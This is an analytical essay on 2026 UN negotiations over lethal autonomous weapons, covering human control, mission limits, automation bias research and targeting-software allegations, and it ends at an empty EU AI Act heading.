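The chair took the provisions on judgement and control into informal talks as a package. According to the United Nations transcript of 3 September, he said that many delegations found the main paragraph acceptable as it stood but that some still had concerns.

The chair described the adopted result to the Review Conference's preparatory committee the next week. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an unofficial transcript of that meeting, the elements require control and human judgement to ensure compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict", specify how people exercise them, and list relevant measures. Human Rights Watch also reads the report as affirming that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement, but complains that the text elsewhere narrows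 the applicable law to IHL. The chair's phrase is somewhat wider than IHL. On 1 September the Asia-Pacific institute had said that the phrase would also cover arms control treaties, for example.

Neither description establishes whether people must still be able to act after launch, and states drew different conclusions from the agreement. Russia told the preparatory committee that human control is important for compliance with IHL but that each state should decide its forms and methods for itself. Austria regretted that a few delegations had made last-minute changes, some of them fundamental. Reuters reported that Washington had sought flexibility in areas including the exercise of human judgement. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) describes the mandate adopted in November, which gives states two years to develop an instrument, so they can return to the question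 of control after launch.

Before adoption, Türkiye gave its own reading of the text in a statement recorded in the United Nations transcript of 4 September. It said that "control and human judgement" does not create a new legal standard and should not be read as requiring constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. This reading is less restrictive than it sounds, because Ireland and Norway had also disclaimed constant direct control. Türkiye understood the rule about mission parameters, apparently renumbered 36(d) by then, to allow autonomous functions, including navigation and self-protection, within parameters that a human had authorised earlier.

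Türkiye's remarks on Additional Protocol I, to which it is not a party, could matter more in the road case. Türkiye said that the mandatory formulations in the text apply to each state only to the extent of its own obligations, and that accepting them did not mean acknowledging that they reflect settled customary law. Norway had based its case for reassessment on the duty of constant care in Article 57 of the protocol. To apply this argument to a state in Türkiye's position, Norway would first have to show that the duty also exists in customary law, and that it requires a commander to be able to stop a weapon after launch.

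## Limits on targets, area, duration and number of engagements

The main form of indirect control is to limit beforehand what a weapon may search for, where, for how long and how often it may strike. A commander can set these limits even if she cannot recall the weapon after launch. She does not know which object it will attack, but she can learn a good deal about what it might meet. She can survey a single valley shortly before an hour-long search and ask who lives there, but if the weapon will search a province for two days, she cannot learn much from any survey about conditions on the second evening. The ICRC told the expert group on 1 September 2026 that such limits reflect existing military practice in the use of any weapon.

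### The measures in the December 2025 draft

The rolling text that the GGE on LAWS discussed from December 2025 lists measures through which states "should ensure" human judgement and control. One concerns people: a responsible chain of command, in which a human assesses the legal obligations. The others limit the weapon:

- Those responsible for its use can adequately anticipate and control its effects, including by limiting the types of target, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements it can undertake autonomously.
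- It cannot significantly modify its mission parameters without human intervention, including through real-time machine learning.
- People can deactivate it in a timely manner, or it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself, or both.
- It operates only within a defined perimeter and only against "military objects".

The limits on targets, area, duration and number define which attacks the commander must assess before launch. The rule on mission parameters keeps the weapon within those limits. Without it, a weapon that learned in flight that lorries often tow rocket launchers might start attacking lorries, which the commander's assessment would not have covered. The deactivation requirement addresses munitions that find no target and land in a field, where they may still explode. The draft accepts a self-destruct mechanism in place of an off switch, so a weapon without a data link can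 meet this requirement.

### A constructed example

The figures in this example are invented. An army sends a drone with 12 small missiles to spend six hours searching 100 square kilometres of farmland for mobile rocket launchers. Some civilian lorries look like launchers to its sensors, and it encounters an average of 0.02 of these lorries per square kilometre per hour. It mistakes 5 per cent of them for launchers and attacks them.

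The expected number of wrongful engagements is the rate of look-alikes, times the area, times the hours, times the chance of a false match:

0.02 × 100 × 6 × 0.05 = 0.6

The drone meets an average of 12 look-alikes per mission and attacks an average of 0.6 of them. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one mistaken attack on a mission is 1 − e^(−0.6), or about 45 per cent.

Now suppose the commander limits the search to 10 square kilometres and one hour:

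0.02 × 10 × 1 × 0.05 = 0.01

The chance of a wrongful strike falls to about 1 per cent, even though the drone is no better at recognising launchers and nobody watches it. A better sensor would have reduced the risk less. If the drone mistook only 1 per cent of look-alikes for launchers, the original mission would still produce 0.12 wrongful engagements on average, 12 times as many as the short one.

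The short mission also finds fewer launchers. Suppose launchers appear at 0.01 per square kilometre per hour and the drone recognises 90 per cent of them. On average, the long mission hits 5.4 launchers and 0.6 lorries, and the short one hits 0.09 launchers and 0.01 lorries. One strike in ten is a mistake in both cases. An army that flew 60 short missions instead of the long one would expect the same 0.6 wrongful engagements. To do less harm for each launcher destroyed, the commander has to pick places and hours in which launchers are more common or lorries are rarer.

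The 60 missions do change how often a person can judge the attack. Before each launch, someone can check fresh information and cancel the mission if harvest traffic has started. This is a good reason to regard limits as a form of control as well as a way of reducing risk, but only if someone actually checks. An officer who launches all 60 missions under one standing order has made only one judgement.

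### What a cap on engagements adds

Suppose the commander keeps the large area and the six hours but lets the drone strike only once before a person authorises it again. Since one strike in ten is a mistake, the expected number of wrongful engagements before that authorisation drops from 0.6 to about 0.1. The expected number of launchers destroyed also drops, from 5.4 to 0.9.

The cap helps most when the other figures are wrong. Suppose the drone always mistakes a new model of grain lorry for a launcher, the army never tested it against that model, and all 12 look-alikes are of that model. Without a cap, the drone could fire most or all of its missiles at lorries. With the cap, it hits one, and the commander can look at the wreck before deciding whether to continue. Norway made a similar argument on 1 September, according to the United Nations transcript, calling a limit on engagements before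 "some kind of reauthorization" a very practical way to keep outcomes in line with the commander's intent.

A cap on engagements limits the number of strikes but not how many people each one harms, so a missile that hits a full bus counts the same as one that hits a parked tractor. The cap also has to apply to the whole operation, because 50 drones limited to one strike each can still strike 50 times, and if they run the same software, they may all make the same mistake. A commander who cannot see what a drone hit has little basis for deciding whether to authorise the next strike.

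### Where the arithmetic fails

The commander may not know the rate of look-alikes. If her estimate of 0.02 comes from a quiet week and families are now fleeing by lorry, the true rate might be 0.2, and the long mission would produce six wrongful engagements instead of 0.6. Traffic is also uneven. If all the lorries in the district use one road and her ten square kilometres contain it, the drone meets two lorries in an hour and the expected number of wrongful engagements is 0.1, ten times what the formula gave. Cutting empty fields out of the search area therefore does not make the mission safer.

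Errors can also occur together, as they might have near the airport in the anti-radar case. Suppose low sun makes the drone mistake every look-alike for a launcher on 5 per cent of missions, and the drone makes no mistakes on the rest. The average is still 0.6 (5 per cent of 12). But there is now a 5 per cent chance of hitting about a dozen lorries, instead of a 45 per cent chance of hitting one or two. The commander might judge these risks very differently, but the formula gives the same number for both.

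An enemy can change the figures on purpose, so a false-match rate from trials is a poor guide to how the weapon will perform against an opponent who has studied it. If the enemy disguises launchers as grain lorries, the army may loosen the target profile to find them, and the drone will then match more real lorries. The enemy may also place decoys beside a village.

The formula still helps reviewers find the source of a disagreement. If one team expects 0.6 wrongful engagements and another expects six, they can trace the difference to how much traffic each assumed and look for better evidence.

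### Duties or examples

On 1 September delegations disagreed about whether an army must use all the measures or may choose among them. The ICRC said that all are required for autonomous weapons, though the details vary from case to case. It considered them already a minimum, since they set no maximum area or duration and some require only that users *can* limit or deactivate the weapon. Bangladesh worried that wording such as "include inter alia" and "can limit" would turn essential safeguards into options. Belgium wanted the list to be mandatory but not exhaustive.

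Israel called the measures practical tools for specific circumstances and proposed that control "can include, where appropriate, the following". Australia could not support wording that required them in all circumstances. Canada and Finland also read the list as not requiring the measures in every case.

Norway thought the chair's introductory sentence "quite clever" because it did not say whether the measures were mandatory or optional. Pakistan would have preferred a duty but was willing to accept the sentence if nobody made the list optional. The wording was skilful diplomacy, but two teams of reviewers could interpret it differently. If a commander set no limit on duration, one team could find a breach and the other could find that she had chosen not to use one of the listed examples.

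The United States differed from both sides. It regarded three measures as always necessary under the IHL rules on attacks: a responsible chain of command, an assessment of the anticipated effects, and measures that limit civilian harm. Feasibility would affect how thoroughly people carry these out, but not whether they do so. It thought other measures, such as self-destruction or intervening during the operation, are sometimes not feasible.

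The American delegation also found the word "can" too weak, because being able to limit a weapon's effects is not enough to comply with the law. In the constructed example, a commander who could have chosen one hour but left the setting at six would satisfy a rule that users "can" limit duration. The American wording would oblige her to limit the duration as far as the rules on attacks require. That is stricter about what she does, but it leaves the limit to existing law, which states already disagree about.

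A duty merely to have limits would require very little, since fuel already limits how long any drone can operate. The duty becomes useful if the commander has to base the limits on an assessment of the place and time. Australia's objection is stronger against some measures than others. It is hard to think of an attack in which nobody needs to consider the area or the types of target, but a cap on engagements would sometimes be dangerous. For example, an air-defence system allowed to intercept only five rockets could not stop a sixth.

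This may be why states disagreed about whether to include the number of engagements. The chair had dropped it from his suggestions, and Denmark welcomed the deletion without giving a reason. Nigeria called it a concrete and important safeguard, and the ICRC, Norway, Portugal, Ireland and Egypt also wanted it back. Norway accepted that the broader term "scale of operation" already covered it, but wanted the guidance to be as concrete as possible. China wanted to keep only the types of target, because it found the references to scale, duration and area too limiting. A cap that a person can renew would be easier to defend than a fixed one, and an army could set it high for a system that only shoots down rockets.

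Delegations also disagreed about when a weapon should shut down. The United States objected to deactivation "in a timely manner", arguing that IHL does not impose time limits on weapons in the abstract. It preferred a rule modelled on the CCW's mines protocol, under which users deactivate the weapon, as far as feasible, when it no longer serves its military purpose. This rule could be stricter than a fixed time limit. If the army is hunting launchers to protect a convoy and the convoy arrives after two hours, the search should end then. But if the purpose is to weaken the enemy's artillery, that purpose may last as long as the war.

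This reflected a disagreement about what the text was for. In March 2026, the ICRC said the text should restate existing rules, clarify how they apply to autonomous weapons and add specific measures (Varella, 2026, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*). Pakistan argued that states should ask whether the safeguards respond to present challenges, not whether the words already appear in IHL. If the measures are only examples, the text adds much less to states' existing legal obligations. By September, Switzerland felt that the group had cut the practical measures considerably, "perhaps already too much".

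### Which measures survived

The drafts and statements from the last days of the session allow a partial answer:

| Measure in the December 2025 draft | Last known position before adoption |
|---|---|
| Limits on types of target, area and duration | In the chair's suggestions of 1 September |
| Limit on the number of engagements | Missing from those suggestions; several delegations wanted it back |
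| No significant change of mission parameters without a person | In the text on the last evening, as paragraph 36(d) |
| Deactivation or self-destruction | In the suggestions of 1 September, as timely deactivation or neutralisation |
| Use only against military objects | Gone by the July draft |

When the chair presented his revised draft on 3 September, he said that part of the paragraph on measures essentially matched the expert group's 2023 report. He probably meant the limits on targets, area and duration, though the United Nations transcript is unclear on this. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report* summarises that report as concluding that states should limit the types of targets and the duration and scope of operations. The group had therefore already agreed on these limits by consensus. Human Rights Watch also did not include them in the list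 of last-minute removals it gave after the session.

Paragraph 36 is less likely to impose duties. Hours before adoption, Türkiye listed paragraphs that used the word "must", and paragraph 36 is not among them in the United Nations transcript. Türkiye said its list was not complete, so this is only a hint.

Just Security's *Expert Backgrounder*, written by a former member of the American delegation, lists limits on the number of engagements among the non-binding measures on which the group had already reached consensus. If the adopted paragraph does not mention these limits, states agreed to less detail in 2026 than they had before.

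### Military objectives by nature

Under Additional Protocol I, an object can be a military objective because of its nature, location, purpose or use. A tank qualifies by nature, and a hill may qualify by location. A school may qualify by use while soldiers fire from its windows, and a ferry may qualify by purpose if an army is about to load troops onto it. The school and the ferry can become civilian objects again within hours.

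In its August 2026 working paper, the ICRC asked states to restrict autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature. It gave the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers temporarily, then returns to its ordinary route before the weapon strikes. The weapon could recognise the bus correctly and still hit a protected object. The formula above omits this kind of error because it counts only mistaken matches. A short duration reduces the error because less time passes between the commander's assessment and the strike. Restricting the types of target almost removes it, because a tank does not become a civilian vehicle in that time.

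The ICRC traces its proposal to earlier versions of the rolling text, including the December draft. But that draft refers to "military objects", which is not the usual legal term and could arguably include the occupied school. The ICRC's wording is clearer, which would be reason enough to use it if states decide to bring the restriction back.

An army could object to this restriction because its enemies fight from pickup trucks and farm buildings. The agreed elements already partly answer this objection, because an attack falls outside the characterisation if people determine the specific target. The restriction would only stop a commander from sending a weapon to look for pickups, and she could still fire a guided missile at an armed pickup she had identified.

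Small commercial drones are a harder case. Soldiers drop grenades from hobbyist quadcopters, which are arguably military objectives by use. Read strictly, the ICRC's wording would forbid automatic defence systems from shooting these drones down unless a person chose each target. States could make an exception for objects that are attacking the user's own forces. Without it, countries that face such drones every day would have good reason to reject the restriction.

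### Weapons that target people

The ICRC would also prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. Its proposed wording covers weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons" and weapons whose target profile otherwise represents people. The first part closely resembles the CCW's definition of an anti-personnel mine. The wording would not ban a weapon that attacks tanks and kills their crews, because the profile represents a vehicle.

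The ICRC's first argument, a legal one, is that it is difficult to envisage realistic combat situations in which such weapons would not pose a significant risk of violations. The people at risk include civilians, as well as soldiers whom the law protects because they are wounded, sick or surrendering. The ICRC also argues that once the weapons exist, police might use them, although human rights law allows force only when absolutely necessary, and armed groups or criminals might acquire or modify them.

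Human Rights Watch supports a prohibition and adds two ethical concerns, algorithmic bias and the loss of human dignity.

Limits on area and duration can protect civilians, but they do less for soldiers who have surrendered or been wounded, whom the law also forbids attacking. If the target is a trench on an empty ridge 20 kilometres from the nearest village, a commander who confines an anti-personnel weapon to the ridge for ten minutes removes almost all the risk to civilians. But a soldier in the trench can surrender in seconds, and the sensor may not detect any change. The weapon's first strike may also leave wounded men who still match the target profile. A cap of one engagement would reduce the danger of attacking them, but would defeat most of the weapon's purpose.

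Governments that oppose the prohibition have mostly argued against new rules in general. According to the United Nations transcript, Russia told the Review Conference's preparatory committee that it saw no convincing arguments for additional restrictions, and that autonomous weapons could significantly reduce harm. Israel considers existing IHL sufficient. According to Just Security, several major military powers hesitate to limit technologies that might reduce civilian harm by making force more discriminate. This argument becomes a serious objection when the targets are people. A machine that fires only at someone holding a rifle might kill fewer civilians than a frightened soldier at night. The ICRC's claim about realistic combat is a judgement about current weapons and battlefields, and better sensors could weaken it.

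A hypothetical weapon that recognises wounds and surrender without error can test whether the prohibition is about control. If the commander keeps it on the ridge for ten minutes and can anticipate and limit its effects, the ICRC's legal argument loses most of its force. The worries about police and armed groups remain, but they do not concern this commander's control. The argument from dignity also remains, because its basis is that a machine should not select a person to die, even a lawful target.

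Advocates vary in whether they treat limits on targets as part of human control. Human Rights Watch asks for separate prohibitions on systems that target people and on systems that inherently lack meaningful human control. The ICRC proposed placing its prohibition before the paragraph on control and putting the restriction to military objectives by nature among the control measures. Yet on 1 September it described control as a layered response that starts by "ruling out systems posing the highest challenge" to control and judgement.

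With today's sensors, the need for human control is enough to justify the prohibition, and it is the strongest justification in a forum that works from IHL. But supporters want the prohibition to remain in force when sensors improve. For that, it needs a separate moral or arms-control justification and a separate place in the text. Otherwise a state could escape it by presenting good test results.

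Supporters of the dignity argument should explain why it does not also protect a tank's crew, who die just as surely as the men in the trench after a machine selects their vehicle. They could reply that the weapon was built to find and attack the tank, not the people inside it. Limits on area or time do not resolve the moral question of whether that difference justifies a ban in one case and permission in the other.

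The November 2026 mandate does not settle whether to adopt the prohibition. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* quotes the conference's president as saying that the next two years should clarify which weapons "can be prohibited under international humanitarian law" and which ones states can regulate. On that description, arguments about surrender and wounds will count for more than arguments about dignity. Anews reports that the ICRC repeated its call for the prohibition as the conference ended.

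### Figures, case-by-case limits or defaults

States could write numerical limits into a text, require commanders to set limits for each attack, or adopt default limits that commanders may depart from if they state their reasons.

A fixed limit on area and time is easy to check, but Article 36's contrast between land and sea is an argument against it. Suppose a treaty allowed any search of up to 10 square kilometres for up to one hour. In a town with two look-alikes per square kilometre per hour and a 5 per cent false-match rate, a search at that limit gives one expected wrongful engagement. On the open sea, with 0.0002 look-alikes per square kilometre per hour and the same false-match rate, a search of 100 square kilometres for six hours gives 0.006. The treaty would forbid the sea search but allow the town search, even though the town search is expected to cause far more wrongful engagements.

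States could instead limit the expected number of wrongful engagements, for example to 0.01 per mission. This would treat the town and the sea consistently, but the attacker would supply the figures and benefit from low ones. An army could also divide one long search into 60 short ones that each fall within the limit. And many governments would be reluctant to sign a text that seemed to permit some unlawful strikes.

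A case-by-case duty would require the commander to set each limit based on what she knows about the place and to record her reasons. This is close to what the ICRC described, and it fits Canada's view that measures should depend on context. Such a duty works in the town and at sea. However, a commander could technically comply by writing "100 square kilometres, six hours, because the launchers may be anywhere". Sri Lanka had a similar worry and wanted core limits to be mandatory.

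Defaults could make such a record more demanding. A text might limit each authorisation to one engagement, one hour and unpopulated areas, and let a commander exceed any of these limits if she recorded why the attack required it and what she did about the added risk. The air-defence system would have an obvious reason to exceed the limit on engagements. For the long search over farmland, it would not be enough to record that the launchers may be anywhere. Amoroso and Tamburrini's default yields only to exceptions that states have agreed internationally, whereas this one would leave the decision with the commander. Armies would therefore accept it more readily, but could also abuse it more easily.

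The starting figures would be somewhat arbitrary, and exceptions could become routine. Defaults still seem the best of the three for area, duration and engagements, because the tight limit applies unless a commander gives reasons to depart from it. Australia's objection to requiring the measures in all circumstances would also be weaker, since the commander could depart from each of them. Strict figures make more sense for self-destruction and deactivation, because engineers can test those mechanisms in advance, as they can with scattered mines.

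## What a person must know and be able to do

The value of a limit on area or time depends on the judgement of the person who sets it. The commander who let her drone search farmland for six hours may have chosen that limit after studying the traffic there, or she may have accepted the figure her planning software produced. A person made the decision in both cases, but whether she had control also depends on what she knew and what she could have done differently.

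### A person in the loop

Military engineers call a person "in the loop" if a weapon needs that person's approval to attack, and "on the loop" if it attacks unless that person stops it. Air-defence crews have worked under both arrangements for decades. *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI* (Bode, 2025) reviews their experience for a commission on military AI that the Dutch government set up. From the 1960s, designers automated more and more of the crews' work because people could not react quickly enough to low-flying anti-ship missiles. On the French Crotale system, software detects and tracks targets, and the operator has a limited time to override its choice.

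Bode finds that such operators face three difficulties. They may lose track of the situation, since they have little to do until they suddenly have to act. The system may be too complex for them to follow, so they misread its behaviour. And they often have only a couple of seconds to authorise or refuse an attack. She argues that these problems contributed to the shooting down of three civilian airliners, in 1988, 2014 and 2020, and to two friendly-fire incidents during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Because she chose cases that ended badly, they show that a crew can fail with a person in the loop, but not how often this happens.

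Proposals for human control, including most of the academic accounts, usually ask for some version of five conditions:

- **Understanding.** The person knows what the system can and cannot recognise, and how it tends to fail.
- **Information.** The person knows enough about the target and its surroundings to judge the attack.
- **Time.** The person can consider that information before the decision takes effect.
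- **Authority.** The person may refuse or delay the attack, and does not face punishment for a reasonable refusal.
- **A means to stop.** A command to halt the attack reaches the weapon and works.

An officer can lack any one of these while having the other four. Suppose she has to confirm approaching aircraft as hostile. She has a good radar picture, two minutes and a working switch, but standing orders require her to confirm every aircraft that the software rates above 90 per cent. She then has no authority, and her confirmation adds nothing to the software's rating. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) uses the term "responsibility-authority double bind" for jobs like hers, in which people answer for results they have no power to change.

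The conditions do not all have to apply at the same time. A commander who launches a munition without a data link needs to meet the first four before launch. Ireland and Norway disagreed with Israel in September 2026 about whether the commander must also be able to stop the munition afterwards.

### Predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability

Some of these conditions depend on how engineers build the machine. Drafts of the Geneva text used four words for the relevant properties, and in ordinary engineering usage they mean different things:

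- **Predictability:** users can tell beforehand what the system will do in given circumstances, or at least within what range.
- **Reliability:** the system performs its function consistently under the conditions of use.
- **Traceability:** people can reconstruct how a result came about, including the data, the software version, the settings and the human decisions.
- **Explainability:** people can understand why the system produced a particular output.

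The anti-radar munition that mistook an airport radar for a military one on one pass in 200 helps to show the difference between reliability and predictability. If it made the mistake on every pass near the airport, it would be less reliable but more predictable, and a commander who knew this would exclude the airport. With one error in 200, she can calculate a risk but cannot tell on which pass the error will come.

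Traceability is of little use to her on the day, but after a strike on the airport it could help investigators find the ambiguous signature in the library, so that the army could remove it before the next launch. An explanation is useful only while she can still make a decision. If a screen showed her that the match rested on the signal's pulse rate alone, she could ask for a check with a second sensor. If the munition had no data link, the explanation would not reach anyone in time.

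An early rolling text asked states to ensure that the effects of autonomous weapons were "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to those responsible for their use". Human Rights Watch quoted this sentence when it protested that the chair had deleted it. The December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS asks only that those responsible can adequately anticipate and control the effects. Participants in an informal meeting on that draft noticed the omission, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, and one delegation wanted the text to prohibit unpredictable systems altogether. In March 2026 Stop Killer Robots suggested that the four adjectives could go in the part on the weapon's life cycle if the chair did not restore them to their original place.

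The words had returned by July. The ICRC reported that paragraph 39(c) of the draft final report required all four properties. It argued that this paragraph, together with the prohibition on effects that nobody can anticipate and limit, puts the ban on indiscriminate attacks into practice. On 1 September, Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) asked states to keep the provision. Later in the session, according to a United Nations transcript, one delegation supported the requirements on reliability, predictability and traceability but did not mention explainability. Human Rights Watch reported afterwards that states had removed all four requirements in the last two days of the session.

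The provision that disappeared from the early draft covered the weapon's effects, whereas the ICRC describes the version that returned in July, paragraph 39(c), as covering its operation and functioning. A munition can function as its users predict and still have effects they did not foresee, for example when it attacks a military radar parked beside a hospital. If states restore the words in 2027 or 2028, the earlier version would be more useful to a commander, because she has to judge the effects.

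Losing the words matters more for traceability and explainability than for predictability and reliability. The duty to anticipate a weapon's effects already requires some predictability and reliability, because nobody can anticipate those effects without some idea of what the weapon will do and how often it fails, but it does not require the other two. Türkiye also put on record, in the United Nations transcript of 4 September, that nothing in the report obliges states to share source code or training data. Withholding them is compatible with explaining a match to an operator, who needs the reason for it and not the code, but it could seriously hinder an army trying to trace an error in a weapon it bought abroad.

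The December draft kept several measures aimed at the user's knowledge. Under these, states should test the weapon (including in realistic simulations), train its operators, provide interfaces that people can understand, and counter automation bias. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) welcomed the provisions on interfaces, guidance and training because they help users understand how a system functions, and called that understanding a key component of meaningful human control.

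### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. Psychologists divide it into errors of omission, when people miss something because the machine did not alert them to it, and errors of commission, when they follow a wrong recommendation despite contrary evidence.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, gave 80 students a simulated flight task with gauges that were always correct. Half of them also had an automated aid that was usually correct. When the aid failed to announce an event that the gauges showed, students with the aid responded 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without it. Students with the aid also followed it when the gauges showed it was wrong.

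*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) studied a task closer to a targeting decision. Its participants, 135 in a laboratory and 423 online, played the operator of an armed drone. They briefly saw images, judged whether a target was an enemy or a civilian, heard a robot's opinion and then decided whether to fire. The robot's opinions were random, but when it disagreed with participants, they reversed their judgement in 58 per cent of cases in the laboratory and 67 per cent online. This made their decisions considerably less accurate.

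These participants were unsure of what they had seen and had no way to know that the advice was worthless. An officer who sees a blurred image and a confident recommendation is in a similar position, but she may have had weeks of experience with the system, and she would be responsible for real deaths. The experiment's results apply more to people who have little evidence of their own than to people who have plenty.

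Experience seems to matter. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft in a hypothetical security scenario, some with advice from a human analyst and some with advice from an algorithm. People who knew least about AI tended to distrust the algorithm. Those who knew a little were more likely to rely on it too heavily, and the effect levelled off among those who knew more. If soldiers behave the same way, a short introductory course could make them more likely to over-rely on algorithms.

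A medical trial gives another reason to doubt that training is sufficient. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, divided 44 doctors who had taken a course on using AI into two groups. Both groups could consult a chatbot's recommendations on six written cases, but for one group the researchers had inserted errors into three of the recommendations. That group scored about 73 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, against 85 per cent for the other. The trial was small, and written medical cases differ from targeting files, but the doctors given faulty advice did worse even though they were working in their own field and were free to ignore it.

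These experiments make it unsafe to assume that a trained person will catch a machine's errors just because she is free to reject its advice, though none of them measured how often officers accept wrong targets in war. Bode adds that stress and rapid change in combat may make people less critical, and mentions a related "action bias", a preference for acting over doing nothing.

### Measuring the officer's contribution

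Douer and Meyer propose a way to express in a number how much a person contributes to the outcome. Their model draws on information theory, which measures uncertainty by a quantity called entropy. If an outcome Z has several possible values, each with a probability p, its entropy is

H(Z) = −Σ p log₂ p

Entropy is zero when the outcome is certain, and one bit for a fair coin toss. In their example of a weapon that classifies objects and leaves the final decision to a person, Z is whether an object comes under attack and Y is the machine's classification. The person's share is

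Resp(Z) = H(Z|Y) / H(Z)

The numerator is the uncertainty about the attack that remains once the machine's classification is known. If the classification determines the outcome, no uncertainty remains and the share is 0. If the classification does not help predict the outcome, the share is 1. The general formula follows the same principle but accounts for everything the machine has measured and inferred.

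Suppose a machine examines 1,000 vehicles and proposes 100 as rocket launchers. An officer reviews the proposals and attacks only vehicles the machine proposed. If she approves 95, the probability that a given vehicle is attacked is 0.095, which gives H(Z) = 0.453 bits. The machine's verdict leaves no uncertainty about the 900 vehicles it did not propose. For the other 100, the chance of approval is 0.95, which has an entropy of 0.286 bits. These make up a tenth of all vehicles, so H(Z|Y) = 0.1 × 0.286 = 0.029 bits. The officer's share is 0.029 / 0.453, or about 6 per cent.

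| Proposals approved | Entropy of the outcome | Entropy left after the machine's verdict | Officer's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 of 100 | 0.469 | 0 | 0 |
| 95 of 100 | 0.453 | 0.029 | 6% |
| 50 of 100 | 0.286 | 0.100 | 35% |

Even an officer who refuses half the proposals contributes only about a third, because the machine alone determined what happened to the other 900 vehicles.

Douer and Meyer then calculate what a perfectly rational operator would do. They measure how well the person and the machine each tell targets from look-alikes by "detection sensitivity", the number of standard deviations between the average reading for a target and the average for a look-alike. If the machine's sensitivity is more than twice the person's, the person's share falls below 20 per cent, because a rational operator would mostly follow the machine. If it is more than three times the person's, the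 share is close to zero. If the two are equally sensitive, the person's share is between 40 and 60 per cent when both are accurate and between 60 and 80 per cent when both are poor.

The share rises again if the person and the machine's designers weigh mistakes very differently. An officer who considers a wrongful strike far worse than the designers did will rely less on the machine, even when its detection is better than the officer's. In the model, the share is the same whether the person must approve each attack or can only stop it, as long as time is not a factor. Douer and Meyer conclude that general policies of keeping people in the loop are misleading.

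The number measures the officer's influence, not the quality of her decisions. If she decided each of the 100 proposals by tossing a coin, she would approve about 50 and still score about 35 per cent. If she spent an hour on each one, found all 100 to be launchers and approved them, she would score zero, even though she would have refused any that were wrong. A low share is therefore a reason to look at how she works, but it does not prove that she had no control.

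A minimum score would also be a bad rule for a treaty. In Douer and Meyer's results, the person's share falls as the machine gets better, so an army could meet the minimum by fitting a worse sensor. It could also raise the score by choosing which cases to count. If reviewers looked only at the 100 proposals and ignored the other 900 vehicles, the machine's output would be the same every time, and an officer who refused just one proposal would score 100 per cent.

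The model assumes that conditions stay stable and that the operator knows exactly how good the machine is and is under no time pressure. An officer in a hurry will probably be worse at telling launchers from lorries. In the model, this would lower her sensitivity relative to the machine's, and therefore her share.

### Approving a machine's targets in seconds

This matters most at present for targeting software. Decision-support systems analyse large amounts of data and suggest targets or courses of action, and people decide whether to follow the suggestions. Bode names three cases that dominate public reporting: the American Project Maven and the systems used in the wars in Ukraine and Gaza.

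The best-known allegations concern Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* that six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers had described a system called Lavender, which marked people as suspected militants. One source said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, and sources said the check was mainly to make sure the person was male. According to the article, the army knew that the system was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. The Israeli military denied that it uses an AI system to identify militants and said its information systems are tools for analysts, who must independently verify that a target meets the legal definition.

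These are allegations by anonymous witnesses, and the army disputes them. An inquiry would need the orders, logs and targeting files to confirm them. Bode cites the article, along with other journalism, to support her warning that such systems may turn people into cogs in a larger machine. She also treats the few well-reported cases as representative of a global trend, but press coverage of one American programme and two wars is not enough to establish one.

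Suppose an officer receives 180 proposed targets in an hour, which gives her 20 seconds for each. The machine is wrong in 10 per cent of cases, so 18 of the proposals are wrong. A proper check takes five minutes, so she can do 12 in the hour. If she picks those 12 at random, she finds on average 1.2 of the errors. If she then approves everything else, about 17 wrong targets come under attack with her approval. She understands the system, has the authority to refuse and can cancel any strike, but she doesn't have time to check every proposal properly.

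The characterisation in the agreed elements may not cover these attacks. It excludes a system when personnel have determined the specific target, and in these attacks the officer approved every target by name. An army could use a machine that does nearly all the selecting and still argue that the rules on autonomous weapons do not apply to it.

The first of two answers to that argument concerns capability, which is what counts on the chair's reading. If the software can pass a target to a weapon without waiting for approval, the two together can identify, select and engage targets on their own, even if the army never uses them that way. Bode reports that most loitering munitions seem to have such a latent capability. The Turkish Kargu-2 shows how hard this is to establish from outside. A UN panel of experts reported in 2021 that forces affiliated with the Libyan government had used it to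 attack militias without human supervision. The manufacturer replied that an operator performs its missions in full, though it had earlier advertised "both autonomous and manual modes".

The other answer relies on the word "determined". When the chair explained what counts as a specific group of targets, he referred to a grouping that the personnel "have themselves determined". On a demanding reading, an officer who approves a file she has not had time to read has accepted the machine's determination instead of making her own. This reading is attractive, but the chair was explaining how to distinguish a group from a class, and he set no standard for how carefully people must choose. A state can therefore fairly say that the lenient reading has not been ruled out.

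If the attacks do fall outside the characterisation, IHL still applies, and the officer must do everything feasible to verify each target. The army might claim that 20 seconds was all it could spare. But the army created that shortage by deciding how many proposals to send her and how many colleagues to give her, so it is difficult to call a longer check infeasible. *How to Prevent the "Guernica of AI"*, a think-tank paper by Küsters and Conradie (2026), also places the blame at the organisational level. It argues that human oversight often satisfies a formal requirement while incentives, political pressure, automation bias and opaque systems undermine it.

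However, a rule against quick approvals would be too broad. If analysts have studied a bunker for two weeks, a commander may need only seconds to confirm that nothing has changed. The relevant time is the total that competent people have spent judging the target, using some information from sources other than the machine. States could apply this test to any attack on a target proposed by a machine, whether or not the system counts as an autonomous weapon. Otherwise, an army could avoid the requirements on human control by adding an approval button so that its system no longer counts as autonomous.

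### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

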